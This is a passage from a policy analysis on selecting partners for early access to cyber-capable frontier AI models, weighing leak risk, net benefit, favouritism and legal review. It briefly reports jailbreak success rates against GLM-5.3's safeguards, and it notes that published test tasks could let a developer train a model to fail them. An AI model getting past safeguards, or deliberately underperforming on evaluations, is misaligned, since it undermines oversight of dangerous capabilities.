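Adding up points also lets a partner's strengths offset its weaknesses, even when it needs several qualities at once. The grid operator gets full marks for infrastructure and harm, but if it can't repair its equipment, early access would do little to reduce the danger those marks reflect.

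### Net benefit

The third rule multiplies the factors that a partner needs together. A candidate's net benefit is

*q* × *H* × *r* − *l* × *L*.

In this formula, *q* is the chance of a serious attack on the candidate, and *H* now stands for the external harm such an attack would cause, not the head start. *r* is the share of the attack risk that early access would remove, *l* is the leak risk that the candidate adds, and *L* is the harm a leak would do. The first half of the formula is the expected harm prevented. It works as in the comparison of two firms under economic harm, except that the reduction in the chance of an attack is now split into *q* and *r*.

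Suppose a leak would cost $20 billion. For the payment processor, a 2 percent chance of a $10 billion loss is an expected loss of $200 million. Early access removes 30 percent of that, or $60 million. Giving the processor access also adds a 0.1 percent chance of a leak, an expected cost of $20 million, so the net benefit is $40 million.

| Candidate | *q* | *H* | *r* | *l* | Harm prevented | Leak cost | Net benefit |
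|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment processor | 2% | $10bn | 30% | 0.1% | $60m | $20m | +$40m |
| Software vendor | 1% | $40bn | 25% | 0.1% | $100m | $20m | +$80m |
| Hospital group | 5% | $0.5bn | 10% | 1% | $2.5m | $200m | −$197.5m |
| Car maker | 3% | $2.5bn | 30% | 0.2% | $22.5m | $40m | −$17.5m |
| Open-source foundation | 1% | $15bn | 40% | 0.2% | $60m | $40m | +$20m |
| Grid operator | 1% | $30bn | 5% | 0.5% | $15m | $100m | −$85m |

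The grid operator ranks third by score but fifth by net benefit. Its expected loss from an attack, $300 million, is the second largest of the six, but early access would remove only a twentieth of it. Its weak security also adds $100 million in expected leak costs. The hospital group and the car maker tie on 9 points, but their net benefits differ by $180 million, almost entirely because the hospital group is five times as likely to leak.

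The rule also determines when the government stops adding partners. The government admits the vendor, the processor and the foundation, and refuses the other three even if places remain.

The British guidance uses the methods in sequence. Officials discard any option that fails a minimum, compare the rest on several criteria if none is clearly best, and then do a cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis of the shortlist. That order would suit early access. Officials can't estimate *q* and *H* carefully for thousands of applicants in a few weeks, but they could apply a security gate to all of them, use rough scores to find the most promising 200, and estimate net benefit for those.

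### What a leak would cost

The $20 billion cost of a leak matters more than any other number in the example because it applies to every candidate. If a leak would cost only $2 billion, the car maker's net benefit rises to $18.5 million and the grid operator's to $5 million. Only the hospital group's stays negative, at −$17.5 million.

A leak does most of its harm before attackers would have had a similar model anyway. If a leaked model let attackers do an extra $4 billion of harm a month, a leak five months before a similar model appeared would cause $20 billion of extra harm, and a leak two weeks before would cause about $2 billion.

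The best estimates of that gap compare the leading closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that the best open models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The institute tested the models on 70 separate tasks and in simulated networks, where the open models were further behind. It trusts the network result less because it had fewer networks to test. The networks also had no defenders.

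A newer estimate shows no further narrowing. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts the Chinese model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Epoch AI and AISI use different indexes, so the two figures can't show a trend.

For Claude Mythos Preview the gap was a little under six months. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and on 29 September published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which reported that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself. In simulated tests, attackers using simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer and has an interest in showing that its caution was justified, but the timing is close to Epoch AI's estimate. A leak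 of Mythos Preview in October would therefore have done far less harm than one in April.

A government still has to be selective when attackers are about to catch up. A short gap lowers *L*, but it also lowers *r* because partners have less time to finish repairs. If *L* falls to $2 billion and *r* halves, the car maker's net benefit is still positive, at about $7 million, but the grid operator's drops to −$2.5 million. Partners also gain less from a restricted model when a public one can find many of the same flaws. GLM-5.3 has already helped to find more than 1,000 critical flaws in major open-source projects, according to TechSpot (2026).

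*L* can also fall without worsening *r*. If tools return only a suggested patch, partners can still repair their software, but someone who steals a partner's password gets much less. More partners are then worth admitting.

### How leak risk adds up

Partners who each seem safe can pose a substantial risk together. If each of 100 partners has an independent 0.2 percent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18 percent, by the same calculation used for the 800 hospitals.

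| Partners, each with a 0.2 percent leak risk | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 20 | 4% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 200 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 86% |

In June, the GPT-5.6 preview matched the first row, Annex A was near the second, and Glasswing was near the third. If a leak would cause a loss *L* of $20 billion, an 18 percent chance of a leak means an expected loss of $3.6 billion. To justify a list of a hundred partners, each would have to prevent at least $36 million of harm on average.

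If each partner has better security, a government can admit more partners without raising the overall risk of a leak. Four hundred partners with a 0.05 percent risk each have the same 18 percent chance of a leak as one hundred with a 0.2 percent risk each. Governments might therefore protect more people by funding better security for partners than by debating who should get the last ten places.

The Microsoft Active Protections Program is the only comparable scheme with a long record. Through it, Microsoft tells security companies about flaws in its products shortly before the public learns of them. Red Hot Cyber (2025) reported that the program had about 100 partners, had run for 17 years and gave up to five days' notice. Microsoft's *MAPP Update* (2012) announced the removal of one member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking its non-disclosure agreement.

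The second case is a suspected leak. In July 2025 Chinese hackers attacked SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) says Microsoft had told the programme's members about the flaw three times between 24 June and 7 July, the day the attacks began. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) reports that Microsoft investigated whether a member had leaked the flaw and then cut back Chinese companies' access.

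If the programme always had 100 members, two leaks in 17 years would mean a leak rate of about 0.1 percent per partner per year. The true rate is probably higher, because the programme may have been smaller at first and Microsoft may have missed some leaks. A frontier model is also more tempting to steal than five days' notice of a flaw that Microsoft is about to fix. A guess of 0.2 percent for a head start of a few months is therefore plausible, but it rests on only one confirmed and one suspected leak.

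The Microsoft programme also gives reason to doubt that partners leak independently of one another. Its new restrictions apply to companies in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government. About a dozen Chinese members were subject to the same law, so if one passed on a flaw for that reason, others might have too. When partners share a risk like this, the chance of at least one leak is lower than 18 percent, but several partners are more likely to leak at once, so removing one may not stop the leak.

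A short list also leaves the developer's own leak risk in place. The outsiders who gained access to Mythos in April apparently did so through one of Anthropic's vendors, and refusing every applicant would not have changed that risk. The *l* in the formula should therefore include only the leak risk that a candidate adds.

### Partners that would find the same flaws

Each net benefit in the example is what a candidate would add as the only partner. Two partners that search the same code will often find the same flaws, in which case the second adds little except leak risk.

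Linux kernel developers have received many duplicate reports since people began using AI to search the kernel for flaws. In April the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman said that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix (Greg KH 2026, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). Willy Tarreau, another developer who handles kernel security reports, said he saw duplicates every day, even from people using slightly different tools, and that this had never happened before (quoted in Willison 2026). By May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, was complaining of "enormous duplication" (quoted in Slashdot, *Linus Torvalds*).

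The kernel is an extreme case, because its code is public and many people search it for flaws. Few people search a bank's private payment software, so two banks that each search their own code will find far fewer of the same flaws. The duplicates found in the kernel also support the case for early access, since they suggest that attackers with a similar model would find many of the flaws that defenders find now.

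In the example, suppose the software vendor's product contains the foundation's code, and the vendor's engineers would find half the flaws the foundation would have found. They report these to the foundation, which can fix them without the model. Giving the foundation access then prevents only another $30 million of harm. Its leak cost is still $40 million, so its net benefit falls from +$20 million to −$10 million.

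To account for overlap, officials can admit the candidate with the highest net benefit first, then recalculate the net benefit of the others with that partner on the list. They can repeat these steps until no remaining candidate has a positive net benefit. This takes more work than ranking everyone once, but it keeps the government from filling the list with ten firms that all search the same operating system.

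Partners can also divide the work. Part of the trouble at Linux, according to Tom's Hardware, was that people sent their reports to a private mailing list and couldn't see what others had already submitted. Partners working in secret would have the same problem. The government or the developer could keep a register of which partner is searching which product. The register needn't list the flaws they find, so a leak would do little damage.

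### Counting the same harm twice

The software vendor scores 5 for stack control because many operators run its product, and 5 for harm because those operators would lose money if the product failed. Adding the two scores counts the number of operators twice. For this reason, the British guidance tells analysts to choose criteria that don't directly influence one another.

Leaving out stack control would overcorrect. The payment processor would then lead the vendor by 14 points to 13, and the foundation would fall to 8, level with the car maker and the hospital group. Stack control also reflects a firm's ability to repair what others run, which the harm score doesn't measure. It would be better to count dependent operators only under harm, and use the stack score only for the ability to get a fix to them. The net benefit formula already separates the two, since dependence raises *H* and the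 ability to repair raises *r*.

Officials using the formula can still count the same harm for two candidates. If the payment processor runs the vendor's software, an attack through that software could stop payments, and officials might include the lost payments in *H* for both firms. The two firms would then appear to prevent a combined $160 million of harm when the true figure was lower. Officials can avoid this by tracing each loss to the flaw that would cause it and crediting the firm that can fix that flaw.

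### Coverage across sectors

A list chosen by net benefit could consist entirely of software companies and banks, because they have large losses to prevent and good engineers, and water systems might get no access. This would be unfair, and it could also make the estimates wrong. An attacker who finds banks harder to break into may turn to water utilities, which would raise the chance of an attack, *q*, in the sectors left off the list.

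A government can reserve places for each vital sector, but it should give them to whoever can repair the sector's technology, which may not be an operator. For the electricity sector, that might be a company that makes controllers for substations. Reserving a place for the grid operator instead would reduce net benefit by $85 million, unless the operator could cut its leak risk from 0.5 percent to below 0.075 percent or let somebody else hold the model.

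*Asymmetry by Design* is more favourable to organisations like the grid operator. It proposes extra help for critical organisations with little capacity to use AI, and puts them in its first priority group alongside companies such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. But it says that a more capable model normally calls for a more mature user. For the most dangerous systems, it suggests giving the model to very few users, who would test other organisations' defences for them, as a security company would for the town water utility. That seems the better choice for the grid operator while *L* is high.

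### When the inputs are guesses

Nobody can measure *q* for a particular firm. Even after the Change Healthcare attack, estimates of its harm differed by a factor of ten, and the leak rate is based on very few cases. One could reasonably object that the product of five guesses means very little, even though it looks exact.

A score has the same problem, but the weights hide its guesses. The British guidance gives an example in which raising one criterion's weight from 50 to 60 percent, and lowering two others, swaps the top two options. The guidance recommends varying the inputs to see which results hold.

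Officials can check the result for each of the six candidates in two ways. The first is to calculate the break-even value of *L*, above which the candidate is no longer worth admitting. This equals the harm prevented divided by the leak risk, so officials can calculate it without estimating *L*. The second is to allow for errors in all five inputs, including *L*. Suppose the 90 percent range for each input runs from one-third of the estimate to three times the estimate, with errors that are independent and as likely to be high as low. The last column below gives the resulting chance that each candidate's net benefit is positive.

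| Candidate | Worth admitting if a leak would cost less than | Chance that net benefit is positive |
|---|---|---|
| Software vendor | $100bn | 86% |
| Payment processor | $60bn | 77% |
| Open-source foundation | $30bn | 61% |
| Car maker | $11.25bn | 35% |
| Grid operator | $3bn | 10% |
| Hospital group | $0.25bn | under 1% |

The case against giving the hospital group the model is very strong. Even if officials had set *q*, *H* and *r* each three times too low, early access would prevent only $67.5 million of harm, against a leak cost of $200 million. The case for the software vendor is also fairly strong. The formula doesn't settle the other two cases, because halving any one of *q*, *H* or *r* would make the foundation's net benefit negative, and doubling any one would make the car maker's positive. The formula also doesn't reliably rank the vendor above the processor, but that hardly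 matters if both get access.

An error in *L* shifts the net benefit of all six candidates in the same direction. Their order by net benefit is the same whether *L* is $2 billion or $20 billion, but five are worth admitting at the lower figure and three at the higher. So a government that doesn't know what a leak would cost can still rank candidates, but it can't know how many to admit.

A strict security minimum is also still justified under most of these doubts. With *L* at $20 billion, a candidate with a 1 percent leak risk would have to prevent $200 million of harm to be worth admitting, twice as much as the software vendor. Tripling any one of the estimates behind the hospital group's benefit would still leave it far short of that. The infrastructure gate is much harder to justify, because it excludes the foundation even though the estimates slightly favour admitting it.

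The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that the government publish criteria for trusted partners, which could include ranges like these. Officials could immediately admit applicants that clearly qualify, refuse those that clearly don't, and spend their limited time checking the rest. The foundation's leak risk is probably the most useful thing to check. If named accounts and a secure workspace halved that risk to 0.1 percent, the foundation's net benefit would double to $40 million, the same as the payment processor's.

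## Commercial advantage, favouritism and the case for published rules

The net benefit formula includes harm to the public but not what partners gain for themselves. A partner can use a powerful model before its competitors can. Companies in many industries "scrambled to obtain access" to Mythos, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, and they probably had reasons besides better security.

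### What a partner gains

Suppose two companies sell security software to hospitals on three-year contracts, and one gets a model 60 days before the other (the numbers are invented). If the contracts expire evenly over time, about one in 18 comes up for renewal in those 60 days. The company with early access can offer those hospitals a better product and keep them for three years, even after its rival catches up. A general-purpose model also helps with work unrelated to security. Programmers who use it to check a bank's payment code can also use it to write the bank's new app.

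A partner may also learn about flaws in its rivals' products. A cloud company that tests a competitor's database software might find 40 serious flaws. The company should report them privately, but in the meantime its sales staff could hint to customers that the competitor's product is unsafe. Investors would also pay for such findings. In 2016 the security company MedSec found flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical and took its findings to the investment firm Muddy Waters, which bet that St. Jude's shares would fall. The shares dropped about 5 percent on the day Muddy Waters published its report. A partner with a frontier model could find flaws like these in many companies' products.

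Membership also impresses customers, since it suggests the government has checked and approved the firm. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warns that the order's arrangements, including the tier of trusted partners, could "harden into de facto compliance expectations". An insurer or a large customer might start asking suppliers whether they are on the list, and a good supplier that had never applied would then lose business.

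Some of these gains are harmless because the partner has earned them, as when a bank repairs its software and attracts more customers as a result. The gains that matter for selection are those a partner makes only because the government and the developer have denied its rivals early access.

### Keeping the model for defence

A contract could allow partners to use the model only "to identify and remediate software vulnerabilities", which is how the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the purpose of the partnership set up by the June order. The order's own protections for confidentiality and intellectual property apply to the government's access. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, noted in June that the terms of those protections and the criteria for partners "remain to be developed".

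But a partner's purpose is hard to judge from outside. An engineer who asks the model to restructure a payment program may be removing a flaw, preparing a new product or doing both. Logs are more useful for detecting cruder abuses, such as a request to attack a competitor's software that the partner doesn't use.

Auditors can't read everything in the log. Suppose a partner sends the model 10,000 requests in a month, and 50 of them serve a forbidden purpose. An auditor who reads 200 requests at random has about a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one of the 50. Reading 600 raises the chance to about 95 percent, provided the auditor recognises a forbidden request. The log also doesn't show what an employee later says to a customer or a stockbroker.

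Someone independent of the developer should read the records, even though the developer already holds them. Google, Microsoft and Amazon were among Anthropic's first partners, but they also build their own models and would have good reason not to want Anthropic's staff studying their source code and its flaws.

Rules about visible acts are easier to enforce than rules about purpose. A partner could promise not to launch a product built with the model before the model's general release, and not to mention its partner status in advertising. Anyone can see a product launch or an advertisement. The partner could also bar employees who see unpublished flaws from trading shares in the affected companies, as investment banks do with staff who work on mergers.

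Banning security vendors from releasing new products would be a mistake, because those products protect hospitals and water utilities. It would be better to admit several competing vendors on the same day. Each one adds to the risk of a leak, but vendors with different customers also protect more operators. Contracts, logs and audits can remove much of the unfair advantage, but the chosen partners will still get the rest.

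### Who says the process invites favouritism

Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the June order a step in the right direction. But he also said that officials' involvement in choosing partners could lead to "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, as quoted in *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*. In *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, published by the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, the institute's Wayne Crews praised the order for rejecting formal licensing but saw hints of a growing government role in selecting partners.

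Adam Conner makes a similar argument from the left, for the Center for American Progress. Without public rules, Conner writes, the administration could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee. It could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the President or his family had invested. Both examples are hypothetical. A party committee would fail most of the criteria discussed here, so its selection would immediately look wrong under published rules, but outsiders would not know about it if the rules were secret.

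The events of June are weak evidence of retaliation against a developer. Anthropic was already fighting the Defense Department in court when the Commerce Department shut off its models, while OpenAI, which had signed a contract with the Defense Department, received a request and a 12-day delay. This difference in treatment fits Londoño's warning. But officials restricted OpenAI as well, and Anthropic's model was already on sale when they learned of the jailbreak, so the cases aren't really alike. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

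No comparable evidence exists about partners. Nobody has shown that officials left a firm off Annex A because of its politics, but this would be hard to rule out because the names and the reasons are secret.

Critics also complain that secrecy helps large companies, even if nobody intends it to. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a letter in which more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish its framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had previewed the framework for selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. The letter concerns developers, but small candidates for early access have the same problem because they can't prepare to meet criteria they don't know.

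Just Security goes further and sees the arrangement as patronage. Under the order, officials design the framework "with AI developers" and no other group, so the leading firms help write rules that can protect their own position. Just Security notes that A&O Shearman advised companies to engage "proactively" with agencies to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners. This is ordinary legal advice, but only companies that can afford the lawyers and the meetings will follow it. The patronage theory explains less well why the government would shut down the best models of Anthropic, a leading developer, for more than two weeks, since officials allied with incumbents should have treated it better.

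Favouritism can also be unintentional. An official with two weeks to approve a hundred firms will think of the ones whose names and security chiefs they already know. Michelle De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls the unpublished list "industrial policy without accountability" and expects that researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate a place on it.

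### What needs to stay secret

The White House would not disclose what its August framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It generally holds that cooperation works better than regulation. The Vice President repeated this position on 29 September at the launch of another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an accord with industry (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

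The government has good reason to classify its tests of models. If it published the exact tasks, a developer that wanted to avoid the designation could train its model to fail them. The tasks may also reveal which attacks the NSA knows about, and a foreign intelligence service would learn from the results which model is worth stealing. Even De Mooy, who wants much more disclosure, accepts that some technical detail should stay secret.

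She compares this with export controls, where the government has for decades published thresholds while keeping its assessment methods classified. American encryption rules, for example, have used a key length of 56 bits as a threshold. A software company can tell from that number whether a rule applies to it without learning anything about how the NSA breaks codes.

The argument for secrecy is much weaker for the partner criteria than for tests of dangerous capabilities, which become useless if developers game them. Publishing a rule that partners must use named accounts, keep findings off their main network and fix most serious flaws within 30 days gives an attacker almost no help. Firms might try to game the rule, but the simplest way to meet the repair deadline is to fix flaws quickly.

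Some facts about selection deserve protection. A list of partners identifies companies with unrepaired flaws, so officials may want to withhold the names until the head start ends. Anthropic evidently didn't consider this danger very great, since it named Glasswing's 11 founding partners at the launch. Intelligence about a candidate's owners may also come from a source that the government can't expose. In such cases, officials can keep part of a decision secret without hiding the criteria from every other applicant.

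The government's need for flexibility is a better argument against published rules than security is. Models change every few months, and a rule written in October may be wrong by March. Officials could deal with this by publishing short interim criteria and revising them with each new model. Like bank supervisors under the Basel rules, they could also keep some discretion, admitting a firm that doesn't meet the criteria if they record the reason.

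### The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

In 2021 the US cybersecurity agency CISA set up a similar partnership, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which brings government, industry and international organisations together to defend computer networks. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it never published clear criteria for joining. Its first members included three cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft), three telecommunications companies (AT&T, Lumen and Verizon) and three security firms (CrowdStrike, FireEye Mandiant and Palo Alto Networks).

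CISA's Cybersecurity Advisory Committee later advised the agency to clarify its membership requirements and explain how to join. That advice carries more weight than a complaint from a rejected company would, because the committee's job was to help CISA.

The Federation overstates its case when it says this history has "proven" undefined criteria ineffective. The committee's advice shows that outsiders found the rules unclear, but not that the collaborative chose members badly or that its defensive work suffered as a result. Vague rules also did less harm in the collaborative because CISA could always invite another company. Early access has fewer places, so more firms will miss out and will want to know why.

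Five of the nine, counting Google Cloud as Google, were also among Glasswing's first 11 partners. A critic could attribute the overlap to favouritism towards well-connected companies. All five also control technology that thousands of operators use, so a fair selector would probably have picked them too. Without written criteria, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, and even a fair selector can't answer the critic.

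### The October memo

Mingyan Iris Liu's memo of 9 October for the Federation of American Scientists is the most detailed American proposal for fixing this. The memo also covers model testing, and its second recommendation is that NIST, the federal standards institute, publish criteria for trusted partners. NIST would consult NSA and CISA on security and invite comments from industry and the public before finalising them. The government would then periodically re-evaluate partners against the criteria.

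The memo lists four criteria that NIST might adopt. All of them contain words that two reasonable officials could interpret differently.

| Criterion | What it requires | What it leaves open | A version officials could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | A significant contribution to a critical infrastructure sector, and a specific function for the model | How much is "significant" | The firm names the products it will search and the operators that run them |
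| Security capacity | "Sufficient" security to protect access | Sufficient against whom | Named accounts, an isolated workspace and a recent outside assessment |
| Public benefit | A commercial advantage that matches the security benefit | How to measure either one | Limits on product launches, advertising and share trading |
| Accountability | Responsibility for overseeing and logging use | Who reads the logs, and what happens after a breach | An independent auditor, a fixed sample and stated penalties |

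The mission criterion excludes very few firms. A sandwich chain belongs to the food sector and could say that it wants to check its ordering system, so only the word "significant" could exclude it. Asking applicants to name their products and the operators that depend on them would exclude the sandwich chain and admit an open-source foundation whose code many operators run.

"Sufficient" security is vague, but NIST could easily make it precise because it already publishes detailed security requirements. The criterion covers only how a partner protects its access, and none of the four criteria requires a partner to be able to fix the problems it finds. A firm with excellent security but no programmers could qualify, so NIST should add a requirement that partners can make repairs.

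The benefit criterion addresses commercial advantage directly, which few other proposals do, but it could lead officials to choose the wrong partners if they applied it literally. Suppose a security vendor would prevent $50 million of public harm and gain $60 million in sales, while a small claims processor would prevent $5 million and gain $1 million (these numbers are invented). Officials would reject the vendor because its gain exceeds its public benefit, and admit the processor, even though the vendor would prevent ten times as much harm. Each applicant would also estimate its own gain and have a strong reason to understate it. NIST could turn the criterion into conditions on partners, which would reduce the vendor's unfair gain without losing the $50 million public benefit.

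The accountability criterion is the clearest, since a firm either keeps logs or doesn't. But the memo doesn't say who would check them.

Liu adds that a commercial relationship with the developer would not disqualify a firm but could not be the basis for choosing it. This rule seems right, because the developer's customers include many firms that ought to be partners, but it is hard to enforce when the developer proposes the names. Officials could ask the developer for a written case for each candidate that doesn't mention the relationship, then have someone who doesn't know which candidates are customers decide whether the case is good enough.

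Drafting the rules would cost an estimated $2.5 million, which covers a team of five to ten people, consultations and the handling of comments, and less than $1 million a year after that. The memo's other recommendation, to have federally funded research centres test the models, would cost roughly $30 million to $75 million in the first year. Cost is therefore a poor reason not to publish partner criteria, even if the drafting costs several times the estimate.

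NIST is a sensible choice to write the criteria, but it isn't fully independent. It belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary signed the letter that created Annex A. According to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told NIST's AI centre to stop issuing public reports on the models it assessed, days after President Trump signed the June order. Public comment offers some protection, since outsiders would see a draft and could object if the final version changed in one company's favour. Liu wanted NIST to publish the criteria before anyone chose partners. By October it was too late to do that for the firms left out in June, but it was still possible for the next model.

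### A fair procedure

Good criteria need a procedure that makes officials follow them. First, a refused firm should be told why. De Mooy wants developers who face an adverse decision to receive a written explanation, with only narrow redactions for national security. She also wants them to have a specified way to get the restriction lifted and a right to appeal to a different government authority. She doesn't extend this to partners, but it would suit them equally well. For example, a water company that learns it was refused because contractors share its passwords can change the passwords and apply again.

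An appeal can take longer than the head start lasts. A company that loses a federal contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which has up to 100 days to decide. If the head start were 90 days, a firm that won an appeal on the same timetable on the 100th day would get the model after attackers had something comparable.

The government can avoid this by approving partners before there is a model to share. Firms would apply to a standing pool at any time of year, and a refused firm could appeal without the pressure of a deadline. When a new model arrived, officials and the developer would choose from the pool based on which products the model was likely to help repair. They would still need to offer a quick second review to firms in the pool that they passed over, perhaps by one official from another agency within ten days.

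Federal criminal law bars executive branch employees from taking part in decisions that affect their own finances, but it exempts the President and the Vice President and doesn't cover the developer's staff, who help select partners. Amazon and Google, for example, both large investors in Anthropic, were among Glasswing's first partners. They would qualify because they control shared technology, so a ban on partners with financial ties to a selector would make hospitals that rely on that technology less safe. It would be enough to require each selector to disclose such ties and to let someone else decide those cases.

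Partner status should expire, because firms change owners, lose engineers and drop products. A one-year term would work if renewal depended on what the partner had repaired rather than on a new description of its qualifications. The government has to remove a partner immediately if it suspects a leak, but it can give its reasons and a chance to reply within days. For lesser breaches it should give notice first.

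Outsiders also need a way to check the whole system. Tech Policy Press noted in June that the order gave no role to GAO and did not require an unclassified summary for Congress. De Mooy proposes annual statistics on the models that officials review. The government could also publish how many firms applied to be partners, how many were accepted and how many were refused, by sector and size. Congress could then question officials if, for example, large companies were accepted ten times as often as small ones with similar security scores.

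Large companies have departments that fill in forms, so a long application would favour them almost as much as secret rules would. Just Security warns that making the present arrangement mandatory would lock in the leading firms' advantage. That danger is real if the leading firms write the rules. A short form, a public draft of the rules and help for small applicants would reduce it. Even if the published rules were imperfect, a small utility would be better off with them than with secret ones.

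### Going to court

The June order creates no enforceable right, so an excluded firm would have to sue under another law. People who challenge federal agencies usually use the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions. In 2021 a federal judge used it to block the Pentagon's listing of the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company. The Pentagon's main evidence was Xiaomi's investment in 5G and AI and an award given to its founder.

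The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the court review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. An American utility left off Annex A in June therefore could not have asked a court to find its omission arbitrary. Commerce Department rules let a person "directly and adversely affected" appeal within 45 days, but the appeal goes to an official in the same department. The controls lasted only 18 days. Officials might also have said that the controls affected the utility only indirectly, because the letters were addressed to Anthropic.

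Despite the exemption, firms can still bring two kinds of claim, one of which is that the department exceeded its legal powers. In 2025 the Supreme Court described such claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", but this one is stronger than most because it is unclear whether remote use of a model is an export at all. The government can also argue that the lawsuit a customer brought over the June directive became moot when the controls ended.

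A firm can also argue that the government violated the Constitution, for instance by punishing it for criticising officials. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not pressure private companies into punishing someone's speech on the government's behalf. The rule would apply if officials told a developer to drop a partner because the partner's chief executive had criticised the President. The firm would still have to prove the motive, which is difficult when nobody gives reasons. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had mixed results. According to the law firm HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a California court found in August that one designation of the company as a supply-chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation. In September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation made under a different law.

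Since the end of June, selection has rested on understandings between officials and developers rather than on licences. The 2018 act's exemption no longer blocks a challenge by a refused firm, but the firm must now show that an agency made a final decision with legal consequences. Officials can reply that the developer made the choice, and a private company is generally free to choose its customers. The firm could answer that the arrangement is a licence under another name. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) similarly describes a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Just Security expects courts to reject any mandatory permit system without a basis in statute. But winning on that ground would end the government's role in selecting partners without giving the firm access.

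The lack of criteria makes all these cases harder to win, because judges are reluctant to call a decision arbitrary when they have no rule to compare it with. Courts often hold agencies to their own published rules. If an agency adopted NIST's criteria as binding, an excluded firm could cite them even without a new law, though it would have much less to rely on if the criteria were only guidance.

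Several bills were before Congress in the second half of 2026. The Center for American Progress describes the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts at a legal framework for restricting dangerous models. De Mooy adds the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which includes transparency duties, independent audits and security tests, and the AI Incident Reporting Act, under which the Commerce Department would tell congressional leaders about serious incidents. Conner and De Mooy describe the four bills as covering models and their developers, and neither writer mentions a right of appeal for a firm refused early access. Conner wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever the government restricts a model, but this would help a refused firm only if the law counted limiting access to selected partners as a restriction.

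The bill to extend export controls to remote access could leave excluded firms worse off. It would amend the 2018 act, so a future Annex A would have a stronger legal basis but still be exempt from ordinary court review. The bill's sponsors could fix this by requiring the government to publish the criteria for any list of approved users, and by giving refused American firms the right to have a court check that officials followed those criteria. The bill will lapse with the current Congress if it hasn't passed by 3 January 2027.
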